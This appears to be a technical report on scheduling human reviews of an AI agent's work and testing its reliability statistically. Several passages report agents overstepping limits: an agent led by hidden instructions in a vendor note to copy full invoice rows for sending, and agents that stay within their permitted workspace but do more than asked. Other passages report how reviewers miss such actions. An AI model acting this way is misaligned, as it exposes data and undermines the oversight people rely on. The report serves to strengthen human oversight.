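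For a gradual rise, the accountant gains little by varying the interval. Suppose the risk grows by 0.04 percentage points per invoice, from 0.04% on the first to 4% on the hundredth, and a rollback returns the agent to the risk it had at the last review. If, after each review, she reapplies the rule for adding a step, the intervals are 20, 15, 13, 11, 10, 9, 9 and 8 invoices, with 5 left over. The ledger then takes about 169 steps. Reviewing every 10 or every 12 invoices takes about 173, so she may prefer a fixed interval because it is simpler.

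The accountant may also have no failure curve. Munford describes Derman's schedule for inspecting a machine that is certain to fail by a known time but could fail at any moment before then. The schedule minimises the worst-case expected cost, and if inspections find every failure, each interval is shorter than the last by c. A later failure comes after more inspections, so less work must be wasted to keep the total cost the same. For 100 invoices and c = 4, the accountant would review after about 26, 47, 65, 79, 89 and 94 invoices. Derman's calculation covers only one failure, though, and an agent that fails repeatedly in the first 26 invoices would need a much earlier first review.

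## What changes when the reviewer is a person?

The intervals calculated so far assume that the reviewer finds every error and takes as long to check 24 invoices as 6. A program can come close to meeting both assumptions, but an accountant needs more time to check more invoices, misses some errors, and may pay less attention after many reviews.

### How people deal with an agent's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues modelled when a person should check an agent's work and then tested the model on people. They started from sessions with eight participants, whose five tasks included booking a hotel, filling a shopping cart and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants checked every step of the first task. In the other four, they checked the work only at the end, thinking aloud as they searched for errors.

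Most of the reviewers worked in the same four stages. They first checked whether the final screen showed what they expected. If it did not, they diagnosed the fault by inspecting the steps in order from the beginning. (In one hotel booking, the agent's list of actions included a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.) They then told the agent how to correct the first wrong step, and waited while it redid everything from there. Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

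Participants failed to identify an error in five trials. Two of these were hotel bookings in which the agent had picked a slightly more expensive room with better transport, which is not clearly wrong. The other three were in Overcooked, a cooking video game, where people saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked where it began because they expected the agent to fix it later. In two invoice trials, participants preferred to download the spreadsheet and fix it themselves. An accountant who finds one wrong match may well do the same, and then the agent has nothing to redo.

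The model leaves these cases out. It assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, that an error spoils the steps after it, and that a review catches every error.

### Placing the reviews

In the model, each step has its own chance of success, and each stage of a review has its own duration. Dynamic programming finds the best schedule by solving the last step first and working backwards.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. They leave out the time to explain a correction because it doesn't affect the schedule in their model.

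Suppose the first four steps are known to be correct. Reviewing step 5 takes one unit. The step has a 15% chance of being wrong, and if it is, inspecting it takes one more unit, redoing it takes another, and the person then reviews it again. The expected time is (1 + 0.15 × 2)/0.85, or 1.53 units. With two steps left to review, the person can review after step 4 or wait until step 5. Waiting takes 2.39 units on average and reviewing after step 4 takes 3.06, so waiting is better. Repeating this comparison for each earlier step gives the times below, which leave out the agent's first pass through the steps.

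| Reviews after steps | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 9.0 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 8.0 |
| 2 and 5 | 7.5 |
| 5 only | 9.7 |

Zhou and colleagues say the best schedule for this example is to review after steps 2, 3 and 5. But reviewing only after steps 2 and 5 takes about 6% less time, according to their formula and printed values. Both schedules place the first review right after the two weakest steps.

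They also ran the model on a 16-step image-editing task. If each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, the model places a review after nearly every step. The number of reviews drops quickly once the success rate passes 80%, and at 99% only the final review remains. When the researchers made four steps in the middle less reliable than the rest, the reviews clustered around those four.

When every step of a task carries the same risk, the number of reviews matters much more than their exact placement, which adds little. Zhou and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs of schedules that placed reviews at random with a chosen frequency, and the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best of these.

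### The test with 48 people

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and Overcooked (16 steps) tasks. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single review at the end. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and planted errors modelled on real agents' failures.

Intermediate reviews cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate reviews and 7 preferred a single review at the end.

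The time saved depended heavily on when the error occurred. Intermediate reviews cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they lengthened the task by 4.5%, because the earlier reviews had found nothing.

It is hard to say how large the saving would be with a real agent. The compared trials all contained an error, and each person's one error-free trial was included only so that they couldn't assume there would be one. At the accuracies that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and extra reviews would only slow those down. On the other hand, real first errors tend to come early. Among runs that contain an error, a constant 9% risk at each of 12 steps would put the first error in the first third of the task 46% of the time and in the last third 22% of the time.

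A bigger problem for our accountant is that the participants had nothing else to do. They watched a loading screen while the agent ran, which took 78% of the total time. Most of the time saved came from having less work to redo, although participants spent more time confirming results. Someone who answers email while the agent runs would gain less from the shorter wait and would lose some concentration at every interruption. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the reviews disrupted their flow, but they had no other work for the reviews to interrupt.

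### Reading more steps takes longer

Part of the work of a review is fixed. The accountant has to stop what she is doing, open the ledger and remember what the agent was supposed to do. The rest of the work grows with each entry she reads.

The experiment suggests that review time has both a fixed part and a part that grows with the amount of work reviewed. When people reviewed in stages, the average time per confirmation fell by 38%. Reviewing in stages means at least two reviews, so each covered roughly half the task or less. If review time depended only on the amount of work, it would have fallen by about half or more, and if it were fixed, it would not have fallen at all.

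Let f be the fixed part and g the cost of reading one step, both measured in agent steps. The cost per useful step becomes

(k + f + gk) / (k × S(k)).

This has the same best interval as the constant-risk formula with c = f/(1 + g). In the running example, the risk is 2% per invoice and a review takes as long as 4 agent steps, which gave an interval of 12. If those 4 steps cover only the fixed part of the review, and reading each invoice takes as long as one more agent step, then c is 2 and the best interval falls to 9. If there is no fixed part, c is zero and the formula gives an interval of one step.

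If the accountant keeps the interval at 12, each finished invoice takes only 1.4% more work than at 9. Her reading adds much more, raising the work per finished invoice to the equivalent of 2.93 steps, from 1.70 when her reading wasn't counted.

These figures weight her time and the agent's time equally. If the agent's time is worth almost nothing, only her effort counts, c becomes f/g, and the best interval goes back to 12. She then spends about 1.7 step-equivalents on each finished invoice, while the agent spends about 1.3, so she could not keep up with even one agent that worked without waiting for her. Longer intervals don't solve this, because she still has to read every entry. To supervise more agents, she has to read less of each ledger, for example by sampling the entries, and she will miss more errors.

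### Errors that the reviewer misses

The detection rate, d, is the share of faulty groups of invoices that the accountant catches. Suppose it is 0.8. At an interval of 12, the agent gets 78.5% of groups right and 21.5% wrong. She misses a fifth of the wrong ones, or 4.3% of all groups. She therefore accepts 82.8% of groups, and about 5% of those contain an error.

Zhao and colleagues derive an exact law for the errors that imperfect checks let through. The next table shows the same reasoning applied to whole groups of invoices, assuming the accountant never rejects a correct group.

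| Interval | Detection rate | Share of accepted groups that are faulty | Faulty groups per 100 accepted invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.4% | 0.41 |
| 6 | 80% | 2.5% | 0.42 |
| 12 | 80% | 5.2% | 0.43 |
| 24 | 80% | 11.1% | 0.46 |
| 6 | 90% | 1.3% | 0.21 |
| 6 | 60% | 4.9% | 0.82 |

A shorter interval makes each accepted group less likely to contain an error, but there are more groups, so the ledger ends up with almost as many errors. Going from 12 invoices to 6 helps only if the accountant also reads more carefully. The number of missed errors halves if her detection rate rises to 90%, but nearly doubles if the extra reviews tire her and the rate falls to 60%.

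Counting only effort makes a careless reviewer look better than a careful one. At an interval of 12, with a fixed 4 steps per review, each finished invoice takes 1.70 steps with a perfect reviewer, 1.61 with one who misses a fifth of faulty groups, and 1.33 with one who approves everything. The formula therefore needs a penalty for each missed error.

Short intervals do help when errors spread. If a wrong match distorts the running balance, the accountant has another chance to notice at the next review, which comes twice as soon at an interval of 6 as at 12. She would then have to restore the ledger from before the last group she accepted, so she needs to keep older copies. She may also miss the error again for the same reason she missed it the first time.

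### How often do people catch an agent's errors?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead it to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks permission to send. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request to something that happened several steps earlier.

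The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The requests covered email, documents and purchasing. Twenty people used each of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
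| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw more evidence caught more unsafe requests but took longer. Between the first and last screens, the share of unsafe requests they caught rose from 45% to about 76%, and the median review time doubled. Linking the events may have helped beyond what the log did, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

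People did not clearly miss more unsafe requests when the history was longer. With the full log, they approved 33% of unsafe requests in 12-step workflows and 32% in shorter ones. With linked events, they approved 22% and 27%, respectively. Each percentage comes from only 60 decisions. The reviewers also judged one pending action at a time, whereas an accountant who checks 12 separate finished matches has more places to overlook a mistake.

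These rates are much better than those of Anthropic's paid testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and half the requests were unsafe, whereas the testers had coding work to do and met a single dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones. People may therefore look harder when there is more to find, although neither study varied this. If so, this favors longer intervals. At a 2% risk per invoice, a person who reviews one invoice at a time finds something to correct at most 2% of the time, about as rarely as Claude Code users reject a permission prompt. If the person reviews 12 at a time, 22% of the groups contain an error.

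A clearer display can also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Hossain and colleagues cite Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), who found that an interface that helped people find errors in agents' records faster also increased their false confidence. A neat summary at a handback could have the same effect if the accountant reads it instead of the ledger.

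### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

The best evidence that reviewers miss more as they do more reviews comes from Anthropic's testers, whose detection rate had fallen sharply by the time they had seen 50 prompts. If reviews are perfect, the accountant reaches her 50th review after about 470 finished invoices at an interval of 12, but after about 96 at an interval of 2. A ledger review takes more thought than a permission prompt, so her attention may fall more slowly than the testers' did, or she may tire sooner.

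Evidence over months is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 repeat reviewers of code changes that AI agents wrote for public software projects. The reviews span seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

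Yu and colleagues think approval most likely rose because of habituation, with people approving more by reflex. They point out that the code changes stayed about the same size, and that approval rose more consistently with a person's experience than with the date.

But the agents also received updates during those months, and the researchers didn't measure code quality. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during that time. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers came to trust agents in particular, but we would expect the same pattern if the agents had improved. A general loss of attention would probably have raised approvals for both. The decline in comments is weaker support than it seems, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to comment on.

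The same data suggest there may be too few reviewers. The median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect a growing backlog, though a change in when agents submitted their work could also explain it. If an agent has to stop for half a day at each handback, the wait delays the work far more than the reading does, and extra reviews are practical only if the agent has other work to do.

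People who find reviews too frequent may switch them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of file damage by agents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect clear, for instance by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do. These counts don't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

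A long run of approvals is poor evidence that an agent needs fewer reviews. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Several participants also described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to. A reviewer who checks only whether an action is allowed would miss the extra actions.

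### Fewer deep reviews or frequent quick ones?

The results from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Suppose the accountant's quick review performs like their first screen and a thorough review like their last, including how often people wrongly reject correct work. With a 2% risk per invoice, 100 accepted invoices would then require the following.

| Routine | Faulty groups accepted | Agent steps | Review time |
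|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review every 6 invoices | 1.2 | 114 | 5.2 min |
| Quick review every 12 | 1.2 | 119 | 2.7 min |
| Thorough review every 6 | 0.6 | 127 | 11.7 min |
| Thorough review every 12 | 0.6 | 138 | 6.4 min |

Thorough reviews halve the number of missed errors at either interval, while reviewing twice as often barely changes that number. A thorough review every 12 invoices takes 24 more agent steps and about 70 more seconds of reading than a quick review every 6. If a step takes ten seconds, as it did in two of Zhou and colleagues' three tasks, the thorough routine saves time overall when a missed error takes more than about eight and a half minutes to correct. Correcting a payment to the wrong supplier would probably take longer.

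This case for deeper reviews assumes that a thorough review takes 33 seconds whether it covers 6 invoices or 12, which is doubtful. If reading 12 takes twice as long, the longer interval saves no review time and wastes more of the agent's work, so a thorough review every 6 invoices is better. The best interval between thorough reviews therefore depends on how much of the review time is fixed and how much grows with the number of invoices.

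*The Intervention Penalty* (2026) gives a different reason for fewer reviews. It argues that frequent human intervention degrades an agent's work, much as micromanagement degrades an employee's. Its evidence is a simulation built on a mathematical model of that penalty, so it can show what would follow if the penalty exists, but not whether it occurs in real agents.

Frequent light reviews are easier to justify near the start of a job. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the savings came from catching early errors, and one participant compared the agent to a new employee whose work needs checking until they have earned some trust. An early review can also show, perhaps at a glance, that the agent has misunderstood the request.

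*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to concentrate reviews early. In its model, an agent builds a document in stages and drifts away from what the person wants until the next review. The person has a fixed number of reviews and rereads the whole draft each time, so later reviews take more work. Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between reviews should then stay the same or grow. If reviews took no work, the gaps should be nearly equal.

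They tested several schedules on ten web pages, each built in ten stages with three reviews. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave an average quality of 7.74 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for stages 2, 5 and 8, and 6.58 for stages 7, 8 and 9. The first two scores are too close to show which schedule produces better pages, but the earlier one required a third less reading. In a second test, on 40 summaries of related research, the timing of the three reviews made little difference to quality. Language models served as both reviewer and judge, so neither test measures human attention.

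The result doesn't apply directly to reviewing a ledger. An accountant who reads only the invoices added since the last review does about the same amount of work each time, so she has no such reason to lengthen the later intervals. A hazard that rises during the agent's session would be a reason to shorten them.

A company could choose between deep and light reviews by running an experiment on its own staff. It would plant errors in copies of real ledgers and randomly assign accountants to review 6 or 12 invoices at a time, quickly or thoroughly. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people who expect an error in every other group may look harder than usual. The accountants should also do their normal work between reviews, so that the results include the effect of switching tasks.

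The company would record how many faulty groups each accountant caught, how many correct groups they rejected, and how long each review took. Comparing review times for 6 and 12 invoices would show how much of the time is fixed and how much grows with the number of invoices. Comparing early and late reviews would show whether attention fades. If accountants catch 80% of faulty groups at an interval of 12, a drop to 79% at an interval of 6 would cancel the small reduction in missed errors. The shorter interval would then be justified only if it saved enough redone work.

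## How much testing does it take to choose an interval?

Before collecting test data, the accountant has to decide what the interval should achieve. She may want the k that minimises total work, counting her reviews and any work the agent redoes, or the largest k at which the agent still meets a reliability target, such as an S(k) of at least 95%.

The interval that takes the fewest steps per finished invoice can be much longer than the one that meets a reliability target. With a 2% risk of error per invoice and reviews that take four steps each, the most efficient interval is 12 invoices, and the agent gets 78% of those groups right. To have 95% of groups right, the reviewer would have to check after every 2 invoices, which raises the work per finished invoice from 1.70 steps to 3.12. A target is worth the extra work when nobody can redo a spoiled group, for example because clients see its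 running balance before the reviewer does.

### Rough data and the cheapest interval

If the risk is constant, a small test is enough to find an interval with close to the lowest cost. Suppose the agent makes 10 first errors in 500 invoices, counting each run only up to its first error. The best estimate of the risk is 2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.6%. Handing control back every 12 invoices is still a safe choice, because cost changes so little with the interval that 12 would cost only about 3% more than the best interval at either end of that range.

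This tolerance disappears if the agent's reliability drops sharply after a certain number of steps. Runs of 12 steps give the same results whether the agent collapses at step 17 or never does, so a test provides no evidence about intervals longer than its runs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a similar warning about METR's curve. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range, and they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line.

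The accountant therefore needs tests at the planned k, to measure S(k), and at longer intervals, to learn how far k is from the point where reliability drops sharply. A few of the longer tests can be enough, because it takes far fewer runs to show that an interval is bad than to show that it is reliable. If the agent succeeds only half the time at some length, five runs will all succeed only about 3% of the time.

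### How many clean runs support a target

Suppose S(k) is exactly 95%. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is 0.95 to the power n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. If 59 runs of k steps all succeed, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that S(k) is at least 95%. A 99% target takes 299 runs with no failures. In general, the number of runs needed is about three divided by the acceptable failure rate.

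Even an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing the test, which requires 59 runs without a failure. A test that allows some failures is fairer to good agents but needs more runs.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed for a 95% target | Chance that a 99% reliable interval passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The tester has to choose a row before she starts. An interval that does not pass may still be good, so *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses three verdicts for agent tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, for instance, a 90% success rate is inconclusive after 100 runs but passes after 200.

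Published advice often calls for less evidence than this. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) recommends 10 reruns per test in ordinary cases, with at least 90% passing, and 50 reruns without a failure in high-risk cases. With 95% confidence, 9 successes in 10 show a reliability of at least about 61%, and 50 in 50 show at least about 94%. The benchmark by Khanal and colleagues has 33 tasks for each combination of domain and length. An agent that attempted each task once and solved all 33 would have shown a reliability of at least 91% at the same confidence level.

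### Ten domains at once

A company that uses the agent in ten domains may want to be 95% confident that all ten intervals meet the target. If it runs 59 tests per domain and the true success rate is 95% in every domain, there is about a 39% chance that at least one domain will pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the domains, which gives each 0.5%. That raises the requirement from 59 clean runs per domain to 104, or 1,040 in total.

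A refinement by Holm, which Bhardwaj applies to test suites, ranks the domains from strongest evidence to weakest and relaxes the requirement each time a domain passes. The first domain needs 104 clean runs, the second 102, and the last 59, for a total of 883. But the procedure stops at the first domain that falls short, so a domain with fewer runs can pass only if every domain ranked above it has passed.

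The company could reduce testing much further by guaranteeing only the average reliability across domains. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares the two approaches in a simplified case with equally sized groups. Estimating the average from separately guaranteed groups multiplies the data needed by roughly the number of groups, so ten domains would take about ten times as much. But the company can't use the average to set k for each domain, because nine domains at 99% and one at 60% still average just over 95%.

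Bhardwaj puts the price of one complex run on a frontier model at $5–15, so 1,040 runs would cost about $5,000 to $16,000, not including the cost of checking the results.

### What a labelled run reveals

Testing takes fewer runs if a reviewer marks the step at which the first spoiling error entered, because each run then gives a result for many intervals. A run whose first such error came at step 23 is a success for every interval up to 22 and a failure for every longer one. If 59 runs of 16 steps are all clean, they support 95% reliability at an interval of 16 and at every shorter one. This needs no correction for testing many intervals, because S(k) cannot rise as k grows.

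Some runs end before the agent makes an error, perhaps because the ledger was short or a server went down. These runs are called censored because the tester knows only that the first error would have come later. Dropping them discards the steps the agent got right, and counting them as full successes credits the agent with steps it never took.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, uses the data from each run up to the step where it ended. At every step where an error occurs, the tester calculates the share of runs still going that got through that step without an error, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose she plans 20 runs of 20 invoices. Five contain an error, at steps 3, 7, 7, 12 and 18. Four end early without an error, after steps 5, 10, 10 and 15, and the other eleven process all 20 invoices without an error.

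| Step | Runs still going | First errors | Share surviving | Estimated S(k) from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 19/20 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 18 | 2 | 16/18 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.78 |
| 18 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.72 |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of S(20) is 72%. Dropping the censored runs would give 69%, and counting them as successes would give 75%. All three estimates are imprecise. A standard 95% interval for the Kaplan–Meier estimate runs from about 45% to 87%.

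The method assumes that the runs that ended early were no more likely to fail than the others. This is probably true of runs stopped by a server fault, but it may not be true of runs stopped by a step limit, because a confused agent tends to use more steps. If a step limit stopped the runs, the tester should also calculate S(20) for the worst case, in which all four censored runs would have failed. This gives 55%.

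Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, drew Kaplan–Meier curves from 84,540 agent runs. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as failure, and runs in which the agent waited to the end were censored at step 20. The same calculation works for mistakes in a ledger, although they are quite different from giving in to an early reward.

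### Testing intervals in order

To find the largest k that meets a target, the tester can try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until a value fails, then use the last value that passed. Suppose she has labelled runs on 93 ledgers and a 95% target, so the table of permitted failures allows one. If the second-earliest failure comes at step 10, then k = 9 passes and k = 10 fails, so she chooses 9.

Testing many intervals can raise the chance of a false pass. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for independent tests. If twenty such tests each had a 5% chance of passing an interval that missed the target, at least one interval would pass 64% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for twenty intervals would require 117 clean runs instead of 59.

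The fixed order makes the correction unnecessary. Suppose 10 is the first interval that truly misses the target. The tester can approve 10 or anything longer only if 10 passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance. The later tests don't add to that risk, because she runs them only if 10 has already wrongly passed.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses this procedure, called fixed-sequence testing, to choose settings for prediction models. It proves that the procedure keeps the chance of approving any bad setting below the chosen level, as long as the tester fixes the order before looking at the data. The proof holds even when the tests share data, so the same labelled runs can be used to test every k. The paper's examples come from image recognition and medical records. Using the method to set a handback interval is a proposal that nobody appears to have tried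 in practice.

When fresh runs are expensive, the tester can fix a coarse list of k values in advance, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32, and go through it in the same way instead of testing every value. If 16 passes and 32 fails, she must use 16, even though 28 might have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with the permitted error divided among them, which helps when nobody knows where the good settings lie. Here it would only add runs, because the shortest intervals are always the most reliable.

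### Why repeated looks mislead

A tester who sees one failure in 59 runs will be tempted to continue to 93, where one failure is acceptable. If she sees a second, she may go on to 124, and after a third, to 153. Taken alone, each row of the table gives an interval whose true reliability is 95% less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that it passes at least one of the four is 10.6%.

Each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that someone who keeps sampling until an ordinary test shows significance will eventually get that result, even if there is no effect. In a simulated school trial with 100 interim looks, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found false positives in 37.6% of cases, compared with the 5% expected from a single look.

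An ordinary confidence interval has the same weakness, because its 95% coverage holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. If the tester stops when the interval looks good, she will tend to stop when luck has pushed it up. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that the data alone may not reveal this, so other people need to know how she decided to stop. She can avoid the problem by writing down the stopping rule before the first run, or by using a method that accounts for repeated looks at the data.

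### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets a tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester names a reliability she would accept and one she would reject. After each run, she calculates how much more likely the results so far would be under one than the other.

Suppose she would accept an interval that succeeds 99% of the time and reject one that succeeds 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. Each run covers one interval. She keeps a score that begins at zero:

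- A success changes it by ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041.
- A failure changes it by ln(0.05/0.01), or +1.609.
- She accepts the interval at ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.944, and rejects it at +2.944.

She accepts the interval after 72 straight successes, when the score reaches the lower boundary. One failure cancels about 39 successes, so an agent that fails once needs 111 successes before she accepts. She rejects the interval if a second failure comes within the first 8 runs, or a third within the first 48. If the first two runs both fail, the score rises to 3.219 and she rejects the interval right away.

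By Wald's approximate formulas, which Bhardwaj sets out for agents, the test takes about 107 runs on average if the interval is 99% reliable and 64 if it is 95% reliable. A test of fixed length with the same error rates needs 181. (One of Bhardwaj's own examples promises too much. It compares 90% with 80% reliability and gives an average of 34 runs for the worse agent, where the formula gives about 54.)

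An interval whose reliability is between the two figures, such as 97%, may pass or fail the test, so the tester should set the lower figure at a level she would find unacceptable.

### Limits that hold at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one after each run, built so that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The tester can check the results after any run and stop for any reason. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that these intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary confidence intervals.

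Testing against a reliability target also takes moderately more runs when the length of the test isn't fixed in advance. A simple version of such a test weights every reliability between 95% and 100% equally when it measures the evidence against 95%. Its lower limit on reliability reaches 95% after 88 runs without a failure, or after 134 runs with one failure. The corresponding fixed-length tests take 59 and 93 runs.

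Confidence sequences suit a company that keeps collecting data after it starts using the agent. Each thorough review that marks the first error adds another labelled run, and the accountant can lengthen the interval when the lower limit for the next k rises above the target. If she moves through the values of k in increasing order, the argument for fixed-sequence testing still holds, because the limit for the first bad interval has at most a 5% chance of ever rising above the target. But she will have data on longer intervals only if she lets the agent continue past the current k in some tests.

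### Reruns and new tasks

All of these numbers are calculated for independent runs, but runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. The earlier figure for METR's data, where 83% of run sets were unanimous instead of the expected 60%, comes from Nguyen and Fithian. Khanal and colleagues cite a similar result from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on retail tasks, so eight independent runs would all succeed about 2% of the time, but all eight succeeded in 25% of cases.

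Suppose an agent always handles 90% of ledgers correctly and always fails on the other 10%. A tester who picks one ledger at random and runs the agent on it 59 times has a 90% chance of seeing 59 successes, but she learns hardly anything about how the agent handles other ledgers.

Suppose, less extremely, that runs on the same ledger have a correlation of 0.5, in the kind of model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted. If the tester runs each of 10 ledgers six times, an agent with 95% reliability would pass all 60 runs 29% of the time, instead of the 5% expected if the runs were independent. To lower that chance to 5%, she needs 25 ledgers, or 150 runs. With one run on each ledger, 59 runs are enough. New ledgers are therefore a better use of her runs than repeats, although some repeats help show whether a falling hazard comes from a mixture of easy and hard ledgers.

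The ledgers should come from different clients, because similar tasks also tend to succeed or fail together. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight. Runs launched at the same time could share a fault in the test equipment. Zhao found no clear sign of this effect in METR's data, but the check would have detected a modest correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. Spreading the runs over several days is an easy precaution.

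The sample must also resemble the work to come. If a third of next quarter's ledgers will involve foreign currency, a third of the test ledgers should too, or the tester has to reweight the results.

### Borrowing strength from other domains

A company with ten domains may have only 10 or 20 test ledgers in some of them. Partial pooling combines each domain's results with the average across all domains, giving the average less weight as the domain's own data grow.

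Suppose the ten domains average 95% and differ so little that we give the average the weight of 20 runs. A domain with 8 successes in 10 then gets an estimate of (19 + 8)/(20 + 10), or 90%, instead of 80%. With 80 successes in 100, the estimate would be 82.5%, close to the domain's own 80%. Nguyen and Fithian do something similar in one of their models, which estimates a task's difficulty from the results for that task and from a prediction based on its family and how long it takes a person.

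Pooling data across domains usually improves estimates on average, but it is dangerous for a domain that differs from the rest. If reliability declines gradually in nine domains and drops suddenly in the tenth, pooling pulls the tenth domain's estimate towards the others and makes a long interval look safe there. Pooled estimates are therefore a reasonable way to choose a first interval, or to find the cheapest one when reliability declines gradually in every domain. Evidence that a domain meets a reliability target, or of where its reliability drops suddenly, should come from tests in that domain.

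### Searching for a cliff

If the steps are labelled, the tester can simply let about 20 runs continue well past the longest interval she is considering and record where the first errors occur. These errors will be scattered if reliability declines gradually, but many will be close together if it drops suddenly.

If she can check only the final state, she can double the length until reliability drops, then repeatedly halve the gap between the longest length that passes and the shortest that fails. She might run five ledgers each at 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, and fail any length at which two or more of the five runs go wrong. A length with 95% reliability would fail this test only 2% of the time, and one with 25% reliability would pass it less than 2% of the time. If 16 passes and 32 fails, she tries 24, then perhaps 20 and 18. Testing these seven lengths takes 35 runs and locates the drop to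 within two steps, as long as it is steep. If reliability fell only to 50%, a given length would still pass 19% of the time.

The search runs should not count towards the reliability target, because the tester used them to pick a length that looked good. She chooses an interval somewhat shorter than the length at which reliability appears to drop sharply, and tests it on fresh ledgers using one of the sample sizes fixed in advance.

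### From raw counts to an interval

Suppose the accountant's company wants to set intervals for two kinds of work. One is the familiar task of matching supplier invoices. The other is reconciling transfers between branches, where the agent has to keep track of every open transfer. The figures are invented.

For each domain, a tester collects 120 ledgers from different clients and runs the agent once on each, for 24 entries. Half the runs begin with an empty ledger and half begin partway through, from a verified state, as most intervals will. A reviewer marks the first spoiling error in each run. No run ends early, so the share of runs still correct after k entries is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, S(k). Each review takes as much work as four steps, so an interval of k entries takes (k + 4)/(k × S(k)) steps per finished entry.

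| Interval | Invoices: correct runs of 120 | Invoices: cost | Transfers: correct runs of 120 | Transfers: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 2.14 | 119 | 2.02 |
| 8 | 101 | 1.78 | 118 | 1.53 |
| 12 | 95 | 1.68 | 117 | 1.37 |
| 14 | 90 | 1.71 | 116 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 86 | 1.74 | 108 | 1.39 |
| 18 | 84 | 1.75 | 61 | 2.40 |
| 20 | 81 | 1.78 | 19 | 7.58 |
| 24 | 74 | 1.89 | 2 | 70 |

The tester first looks at the shape of each curve. On invoices, 21% of the runs fail in the first 12 steps, and 22% of the remaining runs fail in the next 12, so the risk is roughly constant at 2% per step. On transfers, 3 of the 120 runs fail in the first 12 steps, and 115 of the remaining 117 fail in the next 12.

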